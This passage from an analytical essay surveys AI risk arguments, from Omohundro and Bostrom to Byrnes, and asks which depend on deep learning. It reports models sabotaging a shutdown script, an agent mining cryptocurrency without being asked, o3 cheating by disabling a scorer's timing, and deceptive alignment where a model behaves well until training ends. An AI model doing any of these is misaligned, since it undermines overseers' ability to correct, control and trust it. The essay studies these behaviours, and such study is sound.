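Bostrom made a similar argument under the name *instrumental convergence*. He combined it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. This thesis counters the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it.

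In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran an experiment similar to the chess example. Its researchers gave language models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. The models could find and rewrite the program that carried out the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not mention shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow it.

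Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions didn't make clear which one took priority. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, it stopped interfering. Palisade then tried clearer instructions too, but some models, including xAI's Grok 4, still disabled the shutdown program.

These results fit Omohundro's prediction, but they don't show that his explanation is right. In his account, the system works out that it can't reach its goal if it is shut down. A model might instead have picked up a habit of removing obstacles because its developers rewarded it for finishing tasks. Better training might remove that habit, whereas Omohundro's reasoning applies to any capable system with a goal that shutdown would block.

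There is less evidence about acquiring resources. Engineers at Alibaba reported at the end of 2025 that ROME, a coding agent they were training by trial and error, had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of their chips to mine cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks called for either. This looks like what Omohundro described, but it is one incident and not an experiment, so we can learn little from it about how common such behaviour is.

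These arguments deserve little credit merely for outlasting the older methods, because they apply to every design and so a change of design can't refute them. They are claims about what capable systems will do, and they leave open how capable a system has to be and when anyone will build it. A model that allows itself to be shut down doesn't refute Omohundro either, since he was writing about "sufficiently advanced" systems and allowed for designers who counteract the drives he described.

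### Claims that assumed a method

Omohundro's talk also contains a mechanism-level claim, although he presented it as a consequence of the same argument. He expected almost every powerful system to end up with one particular architecture, in which a *utility function*, a formula that scores each possible outcome, sits explicitly in its code. The system would choose the action a with the highest expected score:

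EU(a) = Σ P(outcome if a) × U(outcome)

where P is a probability, U is the utility function and the sum covers every possible outcome.

Omohundro based this on a theorem from economics. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could drive round the three cities forever, using up time and fuel without being any better off. According to the theorem, an agent can be sure of avoiding all such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility. He argued that an AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would notice its own inconsistencies and remove them when doing so did not take too many resources. He thought it would also write its goals out clearly, so that later versions would keep them.

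The theorem covers behaviour and doesn't require the machine to contain a utility function. The step from consistent behaviour to an explicit utility function depends on a system that can read and edit its own goals. But a language model's tendencies are spread over billions of numbers adjusted in training, and neither the developers nor the model can read a list of goals from them.

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested something close to the claim about consistency. They gave models the same questions many times and split the errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part that repeats from one attempt to the next, as it would if the model were consistently aiming at the wrong thing, and *variance* is the part that differs between attempts. They defined

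incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. This counts against the idea that greater ability alone makes a system a consistent maximizer. But they measured mistakes on tasks, and a system could pursue one goal steadily while making random mistakes about how to reach it. Omohundro was also describing systems that redesign themselves, which these models did not do.

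Bostrom gave more attention to how a goal gets into a machine. To write the goal of making people happy in code, a programmer would have to define happiness in terms the programming language contains. In one of his examples, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. He thought writing goals by hand looked hopeless for anything as complicated as human values, and went on to examine alternatives, including reinforcement learning and having the machine learn values. Developers did turn to learning, so writing goals in code is now a much less important problem than controlling what a system learns.

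Yudkowsky had already criticized a proposal for learned goals by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested training a simple machine to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what it learned as the goal of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained on smiling people might respond just as strongly to a tiny drawing of a smile. While the machine was weak, it could trigger that response only by pleasing people, so the design would seem to work. A superintelligent machine might instead trigger it by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces.

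In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a framework that separates a machine's goal from its method of achieving it, with one algorithm, a simple type of neural network. Hibbard was right about the definition, but Yudkowsky's objection did not depend on it, because any learned measure of happiness may become inaccurate in new conditions. Developers of language models later adopted something resembling Hibbard's proposal. They train one network to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to reward another. The change of method made this part of Yudkowsky's chapter more relevant than when he wrote it.

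Omohundro described a related failure. If the chess robot's goal is to increase the number stored in its record of wins, it can change the number and stop playing. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the world instead of the record. That advice is hard to apply to a trained model, because training rewards whatever the scoring program registers. In June 2025 METR reported that o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, though in fewer than 1 percent on a broader set of software tasks. In one case o3 was supposed to speed up a program. Instead, it found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and disabled the timing.

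### The sudden leap and the copied brain

Yudkowsky expected progress to depend more on understanding than on computing power. In his December 2008 essay *What I Think, If Not Why*, he gave Bayes nets as the typical example of a deep insight. A Bayes net is a diagram that shows which facts bear on which others, with a probability for each link. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished his exchange with the economist Robin Hanson from the same period. Yudkowsky thought one project could improve its AI so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected many organizations to improve AI gradually, by trading and copying one another's advances.

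Hanson's picture has fit better so far. Several companies have systems of similar ability, and the length of the tasks that models can complete has risen along a fairly steady curve. Small groups supplied important ideas (the transformer paper had eight authors), but turning those ideas into leading models took enormous amounts of computing. Yudkowsky's chapter included a version of this route, in which a promising demonstration attracts $100 million, which buys a thousand times as much computing power, but he doubted that the machine's intelligence would rise nearly as much.

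The debate isn't over, because Yudkowsky expected the leap to come once AI takes over its own improvement, which hasn't happened yet. He also wrote that he assumed large jumps partly because this was the cautious assumption for anyone designing safety measures. The sudden leap has done badly as a forecast of AI development so far, but that record doesn't settle whether to assume it as a precaution against what might happen once AI systems do most AI research.

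Bostrom treated whole brain emulation as a serious alternative to AI. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. He thought this would need less theoretical insight than AI but better equipment, and did not expect it within about 15 years. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, though not yet a working model. The fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons, and a human brain has more than 600,000 times as many.

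The choice of route affects how strange the resulting minds would be. An emulation would start with a particular person's values. For AI, Yudkowsky argued that the range of possible minds is so wide that two designs might be "less similar to one another than you are to a petunia". This shows that alien minds are possible, but how likely they are depends on how developers train AI, since they don't pick designs at random. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to a later book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, points out that today's models start by learning from a vast amount of human writing, which may give them many human-like traits. But human-like writing is weak evidence of human-like motives, since a system can learn to imitate people without sharing their aims.

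One of the chapter's warnings describes deep learning surprisingly well, although Yudkowsky scorned neural networks and compared early hopes for them to alchemy. He feared that researchers would pile up algorithms that worked without deeply understanding how the whole system worked, and would still believe it was friendly. Developers do now build systems they only partly understand, but many of them don't have the confidence in their systems' friendliness that Yudkowsky thought would make this deadly.

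### Did the older arguments say machines would fail to understand us?

The sharpest dispute concerns human values. In 2007 Yudkowsky imagined someone who wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a device that grants the wish by hurling her out. The wisher also cared about her safety and many other things, but had not mentioned them. In a 2017 talk Soares described the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said this was pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

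GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to most moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) concluded that Yudkowsky, Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should now consider AI somewhat easier to make safe than they had.

Barnett separated three things that people often run together:

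1. A machine understands human values.
2. People have a usable function that says how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could.
3. A machine acts to bring about the outcomes that this function rates highly.

Barnett's argument was about how designers could obtain a function that reports human value judgments. A machine could understand our values and still lie about them or keep silent, in which case its understanding would be no use to a designer. GPT-4 would state its judgments when asked, so Barnett argued that a later model could serve as the function. He did not accuse MIRI of thinking it would be hard to make a machine understand our values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 had been made to care about them. He quoted MIRI's own writings to show that its researchers had treated obtaining the function as a separate difficulty. In 2016, for instance, Soares had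 written that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The hard part, he thought, was making it prefer the right things. Human values are complicated, so more has to be put in and more can go wrong. A machine has to be able to represent those values before it can have them as goals, but he thought this was the easy part and not enough by itself. He compared progress on it to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would help a little but leave the main problem unsolved.

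Soares objected instead that a function reproducing an ordinary person's answers to moral questions is not the one a designer needs. A superintelligence would search for the outcome that scores highest, including outcomes unlike anything people have judged. A function could match our judgments in every familiar case and still give its top score to something terrible. Barnett thought this objection raised the standard after the fact, because the story of the burning building is about judgments that any normal person would make.

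Another participant in the discussion explained why better understanding might not help. Suppose that training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data, and that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its chances. Then

odds of the intended goal over a rival = 2^(bits for the rival − bits for the intended goal)

A model that has learned more about the world needs fewer bits to specify human values, but it also needs fewer bits to specify the rival goal. The odds between them stay the same only if learning shortens both descriptions equally, for example by 50 bits each. Learning mostly from human writing might shorten the description of human values by more, but nobody has measured whether it does.

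Other critics asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not have them. They argued that if training can change what a model does, that is at least some evidence that it can also change the model's motives. Yudkowsky's side can point to METR's tests of o3. When METR asked o3 whether its cheating was what the user had intended, it answered no ten times out of ten, so it could tell what the user wanted but had done something else. But o3 cheated in fewer than 1 percent of runs on the broader set of tasks, so the same tests also support Barnett's observation that models usually do what people mean.

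The original texts support Yudkowsky on what the central claim was. In his 2008 chapter, he anticipated the objection that a machine would know what its makers meant. He answered that the code is not something the AI reads and corrects, because "The code is the AI." Bostrom also wrote that the AI in his examples might well understand what its programmers intended but would still follow the goal they had actually given it. But Barnett is right that MIRI's researchers also thought it would be hard to write down or extract a good description of human values, and language models have made at least a rough description easy to get.

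Soares put the choice of what to aim a powerful system at below a fifth of the whole problem, and thought the rest was mostly the difficulty of aiming such a system at anything. On those figures, even a complete solution to the first part would leave most of the danger. Barnett said he was uncertain how hard the rest would be. A year later, he said he had worded his post carelessly but stood by its content. He restated his point in terms of behaviour, saying that many people around 2015 had expected general AI to follow instructions so literally that the results would be disastrous, and that language models generally did not do this.

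### Where each claim stands

In the table, "disputed" means that informed people disagree about the claim itself or about what the evidence for it shows.

| Claim | Method it assumed | Present standing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that design better machines set off an intelligence explosion (Good) | None | Disputed; depends on whether improvements get harder to find |
| Most goals give a capable system reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources (Omohundro, Bostrom) | None, but the system must plan towards goals | The reasoning is unaffected; what the behaviour of current models shows is disputed |
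| Powerful systems become consistent maximizers with an explicit utility function (Omohundro) | A system that can read and rewrite its own goals | Does not describe today's models; disputed for later ones |
| Programmers' hand-written goals leave out things people care about (Bostrom) | Goals written in code | True, but developers now train goals in instead |
| A learned goal can work in development and fail in new conditions (Yudkowsky) | Goals learned from examples | More relevant than when he wrote it |
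| One project makes a sudden leap ahead of everyone else (Yudkowsky) | Progress mainly from insight | Has not happened; disputed for AI that improves itself |
| Engineers might copy a human brain before they build AI of human ability (Bostrom) | Detailed brain scanning | Far behind deep learning |
| It is hard to obtain a usable description of human values (MIRI) | Explicit goals, or values extracted from a model | Easier than expected for ordinary judgments; disputed for a superintelligence |
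| It is hard to make a system pursue those values (Yudkowsky, Soares) | None | Disputed |

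## Which AI risk arguments depend on deep learning

Omohundro and Bostrom argued about capable machines in general. Since about 2019, people who think AI could be catastrophic have more often based their arguments on how developers train real systems. This gave them evidence the older writers lacked, but it also tied some of their premises to deep learning. If developers build AGI another way, some reasons for worry and some reasons for reassurance may no longer apply.

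### Risk arguments that start from training

Developers choose a score, and a training process searches for a model that does well on it, so they don't write the model's rules themselves. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, pointed out that the model might be an *optimizer*, a program that searches through possible plans for the ones that best serve some goal. No one would have chosen that goal, which only has to produce good scores in training. In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its trainers can't tell which until they put it in a maze with blue doors.

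Any method that searches automatically for a high-scoring program could find one that pursues a different goal from the one it was scored on, whether or not the program is a neural network. This couldn't happen to a system whose makers wrote its goal by hand, though they would still face Bostrom's problem of writing the right goal.

Hubinger and colleagues were particularly worried about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well only to get through training. They thought this could happen only if the model's goal extends beyond the current round of training, the model represents roughly what its trainers are selecting for, and it predicts that they will eventually stop changing it.

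They illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach corner B of a small grid, while its trainers want it to go to corner A. The robot runs five times, and the trainers can correct it after each of the first two runs but not after that. If it heads for B on the first run, they correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. If there are D runs after training ends, a robot that waits until then reaches B in all of them, so waiting gets it to B more often only if D is greater than 1.

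If training never ended, D would be zero. The robot would gain nothing by pretending, and would reveal its real goal while its trainers could still change it. An AGI that never stopped learning might therefore be less prone to this kind of deception than today's models, which mostly stop learning before the public uses them. But Hubinger and colleagues add that a capable system might find its own way to stop the corrections.

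In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explicitly assume that developers will train one large model to predict data, then improve it by reinforcement learning on human ratings, and that it will stop learning once in use. Their first premise is that human ratings reward whatever looks good to the rater. In an experiment they cite, people rated a simulated claw on how well it grabbed a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the ball. Their second premise is that models will learn enough about their own situation to exploit raters' mistakes selectively. In their test, GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of questions on subjects such as its own design and training. They argue that models will probably learn goals that extend beyond their training tasks, and will seek power to achieve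 those goals.

The first premise would fail for a machine that learned from a score nobody can fake, such as winning at Go. But no such score exists for running a company or advising a government, so developers would probably still rely on fallible judges for much of the work. The second premise would hold under almost any method, because a machine able to do most human intellectual work could read about how people made it. Ngo and colleagues expected a similar analysis to apply to several related techniques, including planning with a learned model of the world.

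Cotra made a narrower argument the same year in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She described training one powerful network on a wide variety of tasks with human feedback, which she thought might work "with very little innovation in techniques". She assumed that this method would be enough, that companies would race ahead, and that they would make only fairly basic efforts at safety. On those assumptions, she thought an AI takeover was likely. If the first assumption is false, her argument doesn't show whether the risk is high or low. Karnofsky set the same condition in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, arguing that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI.

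Yudkowsky and Soares made the best-known claim of this kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) with "anything remotely like current techniques" and about as poor an understanding of AI as people have now. In their view, developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, so they can't choose what goals the systems will have.

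This argument applies to any successor to deep learning unless its makers understand it well enough to choose its goals. Replacing the transformer, or even replacing neural networks with another method of automatic learning, wouldn't give them that understanding. The word "remotely" leaves it unclear how different a technique would have to be, so the claim is hard to refute by pointing to a new method. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith disputes the claim even for current techniques, because he doesn't think doom follows logically from an AI having strange motives.

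### Carlsmith's argument from abilities and incentives

Carlsmith had set out his own argument in a 2021 report that mostly avoids depending on any one AI method. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would gain it | 65% |
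| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Versions that don't seek power are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| That outcome is a catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

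or about 5 percent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The premises about incentives and about the badness of losing control would hold for any kind of AI. Ngo and colleagues list Carlsmith's report among works that mostly argue in abstract terms. But the third premise depends on how people build the systems, and Carlsmith supported it partly with the training difficulties that Hubinger and colleagues describe. If a new method raised the third premise's probability from 40 to 80 percent, the total would double to about 10 percent, while lowering it to 20 percent would reduce the total to less than 3 percent. The fifth premise also depends on the method, because people are more likely to regain control if dangerous abilities appear slowly.

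### Reassuring arguments that assume today's systems

Optimists often point out that language models learn human values from text. This reassurance depends on training systems to imitate human writing, which deep learning doesn't require. The deep learning program AlphaZero mastered Go by playing against itself and learned nothing about how people treat one another.

The hope that people can read an AI's reasoning depends on an even narrower feature of current systems, which is that many leading models write out their reasoning in words before they answer. A person or another model can then check that reasoning for signs of bad intent. Developers could lose this check without giving up transformers if they let a model pass internal signals to itself instead of words, as they do in the AI 2027 scenario. Written reasoning can also mislead. In an experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe,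 models saw a series of questions whose right answer was always "A". They then chose "A" when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

A third reassurance is that training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, so governments can find the few companies capable of it. That would stop being true if a new method needed much less computation, and more efficient deep learning could also weaken it.

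Finally, many people expect AI progress to be gradual enough to give warning and time to respond. In a discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, one commenter estimated that three years of working with nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover look three times less likely. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also relies on gradual progress when it describes making superhuman AI safe as a machine learning problem that researchers can study "as our models get more advanced". Studying today's models is much less useful if the dangerous systems don't develop from them.

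### Byrnes's brain-like successor

Steven Byrnes thinks that all of these reassurances could fail together. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, the first of two long posts from June of that year, argues that language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers add to them. He expects a successor that he calls *brain-like AGI*, which would use the same learning methods as the human brain without copying any particular person's. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's ability.)

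Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain must fit in the human genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that no one has discovered yet. He thinks language models lack this core, and that developers make up for it with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

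He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, which is

2 × 10^25 ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10^15 operations a second, could perform the computation Byrnes estimates in a little over three weeks at full speed. Cotra's estimate of what a human brain does by age 32 is fifty times higher, and her estimates for training an AI are higher still. Training GPT-3 also took more computation than Byrnes's figure. If he is right, developers already have enough computation for AGI and lack only the idea, so we can't predict when AGI will arrive by working out when they can afford a larger training run. He says it will probably take 5 to 25 years, but that nobody knows.

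Byrnes also expects the last stage of research to be very short. Imitating human writing gives a language model useful abilities early, but he thinks it helps much less beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and hardly anyone would notice it until it could do something language models couldn't. By then, he argues, most of the work would be done, because a system that can reach human understanding on its own can go past it with little extra effort. He estimates the remaining research at 0 to 30 person-years, whereas he reads AI 2027 as requiring millions.

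That stage might last two years or only a single training run. A small group could then build a superintelligence before anyone had used the new method for anything important. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could afford to try, so monitoring large data centres would help only slightly. Unlike Good's and Yudkowsky's arguments, his argument for a sudden leap doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

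In the second post, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why he expects such a system to be more dangerous as well. A language model first learns to write the words that come next in human text, so it acquires human habits along with human abilities. In his partly invented example, an untrained network might produce a difficult mathematical proof with probability 10^-50, the same network after learning from text with probability 0.1 percent, and after all its later training with probability 30 percent. On those figures, learning from text accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95 percent of the improvement.

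A brain-like AGI would get its abilities from reinforcement learning instead. Byrnes imagines someone with no social drives watching a man queue for ice cream. The watcher learns that queueing is a way to get ice cream, but doesn't come to care about the man or about fitting in. Byrnes thinks most people care about such things because the human brain rewards them for it. An AI's drives would have to come from its *reward function*, the code that scores what it does, and he says nobody knows what to write there. With a badly chosen function, the AI might follow the code literally, as machines did in the older arguments, and be kind to people only while that was useful.

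He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because the human brain somehow produces compassion. He guesses that the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code would be enough to produce it, and he is trying to work out what that code would be. Even so, in early 2026 he put the chance of catastrophe at about 90 percent.

Language models could develop the same fault within the current paradigm, as developers train them more heavily by reinforcement learning. In a later post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes argued that most of their ability still came from imitation. How dangerous a future language model is may therefore depend on how developers divide its training between imitation and reinforcement learning, and the term "deep learning" covers both.

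### Objections to Byrnes

Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come many years later than they could have, which is a reason to doubt that such a profitable method remains undiscovered. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, but relies mostly on the cortex, which proves that at least one undiscovered learning method works. The cortex doesn't prove that the method is simple or that it would run cheaply on computer chips.

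Another objection is that language models will reach superintelligence before any rival approach matters. Byrnes replied in 2025 that they never would. He declined to argue the point there, but predicted that we would find out quite soon. Language models have improved a great deal since then. In early 2026 he admitted that, if forced to guess beforehand, he would probably have underestimated how much they could do. He still thought they struggled most with tasks unlike anything in their training data.

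Byrnes and his critics disagree particularly about whether language models can keep learning as people do. One critic suggested that a million copies of a model could each work for a week, and that developers could train the next model on what they had learned. Byrnes expects this to fail in the long run, because the model would also train on its own mistakes, become more confident in them and make more. Developers can test this, and a clear success would remove one of his main reasons for expecting a successor to language models.

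Other critics accept that a new method may come but don't expect it to arrive suddenly. A commenter on the first post expected developers to find an inefficient version first, combine it with language models and run it on a very large cluster. On this view, someone with far more computation would have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The commenter also estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human.

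That multiple wouldn't slow a large company much if Byrnes is right about the starting point, since 300 times his figure is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what training GPT-4 took. The dispute therefore depends mainly on how inefficient the first useful version is. Byrnes thinks that imitation would hinder a brain-like system and that an early version too weak to outdo language models would attract little attention. But he gives no strong reason why a system a thousand times less efficient than the brain couldn't be useful to a company that already owns the chips.

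Another commenter objected that brain-like AGI is only one of many possible successors, and that some would be safer than others. This is probably the main weakness of Byrnes's scenario as a general forecast. He avoids assuming that language models will last, but he predicts which mechanism will replace them, and most of his conclusions depend on that prediction.

 

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

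Byrnes used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something valuable that people had failed to find, even with a $1 million prize on offer. The hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, would limit how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Byrnes granted that billions of dollars might have produced a proof, though not necessarily. He added that many proofs look elegant afterwards even if they took a lot of work to discover.

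The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came seventeen months later, in November 2026. That August, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis but had found a related result while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the main problem was "no closer to being solved". By October, AI had proved a weaker version, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Two organizations that support the proof-checking language Lean and its library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

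Byrnes is still right on the narrow point that many talented people can work on a solvable problem for a long time without solving it. But his example no longer suggests that finding the solution will take decades more. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recalls betting on AI in September 2025 because people had struggled with the problem for so long. The same reasoning suggests that AI may help find a successor to deep learning, perhaps sooner than Byrnes expected.

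So far, the proof does not support the idea that a hard discovery has a simple core. It is about 17 million lines of code, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. But someone may yet find a short proof, and Byrnes was writing about how proofs look in hindsight.

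The proof matters most for a third objection, that language models will invent the successor themselves, as just another step in AI's steady automation of research. Byrnes replied that he expected language models to remain helpful tools, like a search engine or a programming library. He also said he wasn't sure it mattered who made the discovery, because the danger he worries about begins afterwards.

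His first reply now looks much weaker, because Claude has done something no search engine has. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the early search, but credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the work and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People still had an important part, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the first strategies.

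Mathematics also suits language models unusually well, because software can check every step of a proof. To check a new learning method, researchers have to train systems with it, and a method may give poor results for years before someone gets the details right. In Epoch AI's tests, leading models tended to reuse existing ideas. The Riemann proof therefore raises the chance that language models will find a successor by less than it raises the chance that they will prove other theorems.

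Byrnes's second reply is unaffected, because if the successor technology he describes would be cheap and callous, it would be so no matter who invented it. But the companies with the strongest language models would be more likely to find it first, which makes it less likely to come from a small group in a basement.

### The case for arguing from present systems

Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. When asked directly, many of them agree that the methods might change, but they answer every other question as if they won't. If he is right, this is a clear case of bias toward the dominant technology. But the figure is his impression, not a survey result. The commenter who expected a large cluster to come first also denied relying much on language models, and gave reasons for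 gradual progress that would apply to other methods.

People who argue from present systems can test their claims, which is a good defence of their approach. Researchers can watch a claw mislead its raters or give a model a chance to prevent its own shutdown, but no one can run such an experiment on a system that doesn't exist. Ngo and colleagues wrote their paper partly because it was unclear whether any version of the older arguments applied to modern AI. Byrnes can get some evidence from studying the brain, but he can't yet observe how an artificial version would behave.

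They can also argue, as Cotra did in 2022, that the sooner AGI arrives, the more it will probably resemble today's systems. The Lindy estimate gives deep learning a much better chance of lasting until 2030 than until 2052. An early arrival would also leave less time to prepare, so it makes sense to work on that case first. Karnofsky has compared this approach to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up. It becomes a mistake only when someone uses the current direction of AI to predict the distant future without allowing for a change in direction.

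The table shows whether each premise would still hold if developers built AGI without deep learning. The reassuring premises seem less likely to hold than the alarming ones, but this is partly because people can only list the reassuring features of systems that already exist. A successor to deep learning might have its own safety advantages, such as goals that engineers can read and edit, or others that nobody has thought of.

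| Premise | Dependence on deep learning | Direction of change in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training can produce a system with goals nobody chose (Hubinger and colleagues) | Low; any automatic search for a program could do it | Falls if engineers write the goals and get them right; otherwise little change |
| A system may behave well until training ends (Hubinger and colleagues) | Low; it depends on when learning stops | Falls if learning never stops, unless the system can stop it |
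| Human ratings reward what merely looks good (Ngo and colleagues, Cotra) | Moderate; other methods could also use ratings | Falls if a reliable score replaces ratings |
| Developers can't choose what a superintelligence wants (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Moderate; it applies to any poorly understood learning method | Falls if they understand the new method; otherwise little change |
| People have strong incentives to build capable AI that plans (Carlsmith) | None | Little change, or rises if building it becomes cheap |
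| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones (Carlsmith) | Moderate; the evidence comes partly from training | Either way |
| Models learn human values from text | High; it requires imitation of human writing | Rises if the successor doesn't imitate people |
| People can read an AI's reasoning | Very high; it requires models that reason in words | Rises, unless the successor is easier to inspect |
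| Large data centres make developers easy to find | High; it requires costly training | Rises if training becomes cheap |
| Progress will be gradual | Disputed | Rises if Byrnes is right; little change if his critics are |

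## How to forecast across a change of technology

A forecaster can't wait until Byrnes and his critics agree on what might replace deep learning, but can still forecast what AI will do, or what electricity will cost, without knowing which technology will be used. Several methods help, and they work best in sequence. The forecaster starts with the job and its price, allows for a change of technology, checks the result against an estimate made without reference to any technology, and then plans for the forecast to be wrong.

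### Start with the job and its price

Computation is the best-known example of a task whose price kept falling while the devices that performed it changed. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates its cost from 1850 to 2006, using data on some 250 machines. One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. The price of that unit fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Over those years people moved from pencil and paper to mechanical calculators, relays (switches worked by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, transistors and finally microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one integrated circuit. The table converts Nordhaus's rates into ordinary annual percentages.

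| Years | Main devices | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Hand calculation, mechanical calculators, relays | Under 1% |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | Vacuum tubes, then transistors | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors, first microprocessors | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | Transistors, then microprocessors | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 46% |

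The switch from vacuum tubes to transistors hardly affected how fast computation became cheaper. Someone in 1955 who had never heard of transistors could have extended the previous decade's rate and predicted that computation would be about 90 times cheaper by 1965. It became about 70 times cheaper.

The same method would have failed in 1944. At the old rate, computation would have become about 11 percent cheaper in twenty years, but electronics made it more than 6,000 times cheaper. The rate also jumped in the mid-1980s, when no new device was taking over, and Nordhaus could not explain why progress had slowed before that. So a function-level trend protects against some changes of device, but its slope can still change, with or without a new technology. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly,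 though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

This method needs a unit that still means the same thing after the technology changes, and DARPA's rules per second did not. Nordhaus had to link several measures, from addition speed on early calculators to modern tests that include simulations in particle physics. He thought this probably understated the fall in the price of computing, because no one could have done today's tasks on the early machines at any price.

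The job a technology does can also disappear. Van der Duin, Trott and Ortt (2024), in *Failed technology management*, describe how organizations fix on one technology for a future problem and overlook other solutions. In their example, flying cars are proposed as a way to avoid traffic jams. Some workshop participants pointed out that flying cars would need extensive automation, and that the same automation in ordinary cars would probably clear many of the jams. Forecasting demand for getting across town would therefore be safer than forecasting demand for getting over traffic.

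### How far to trust a cost trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

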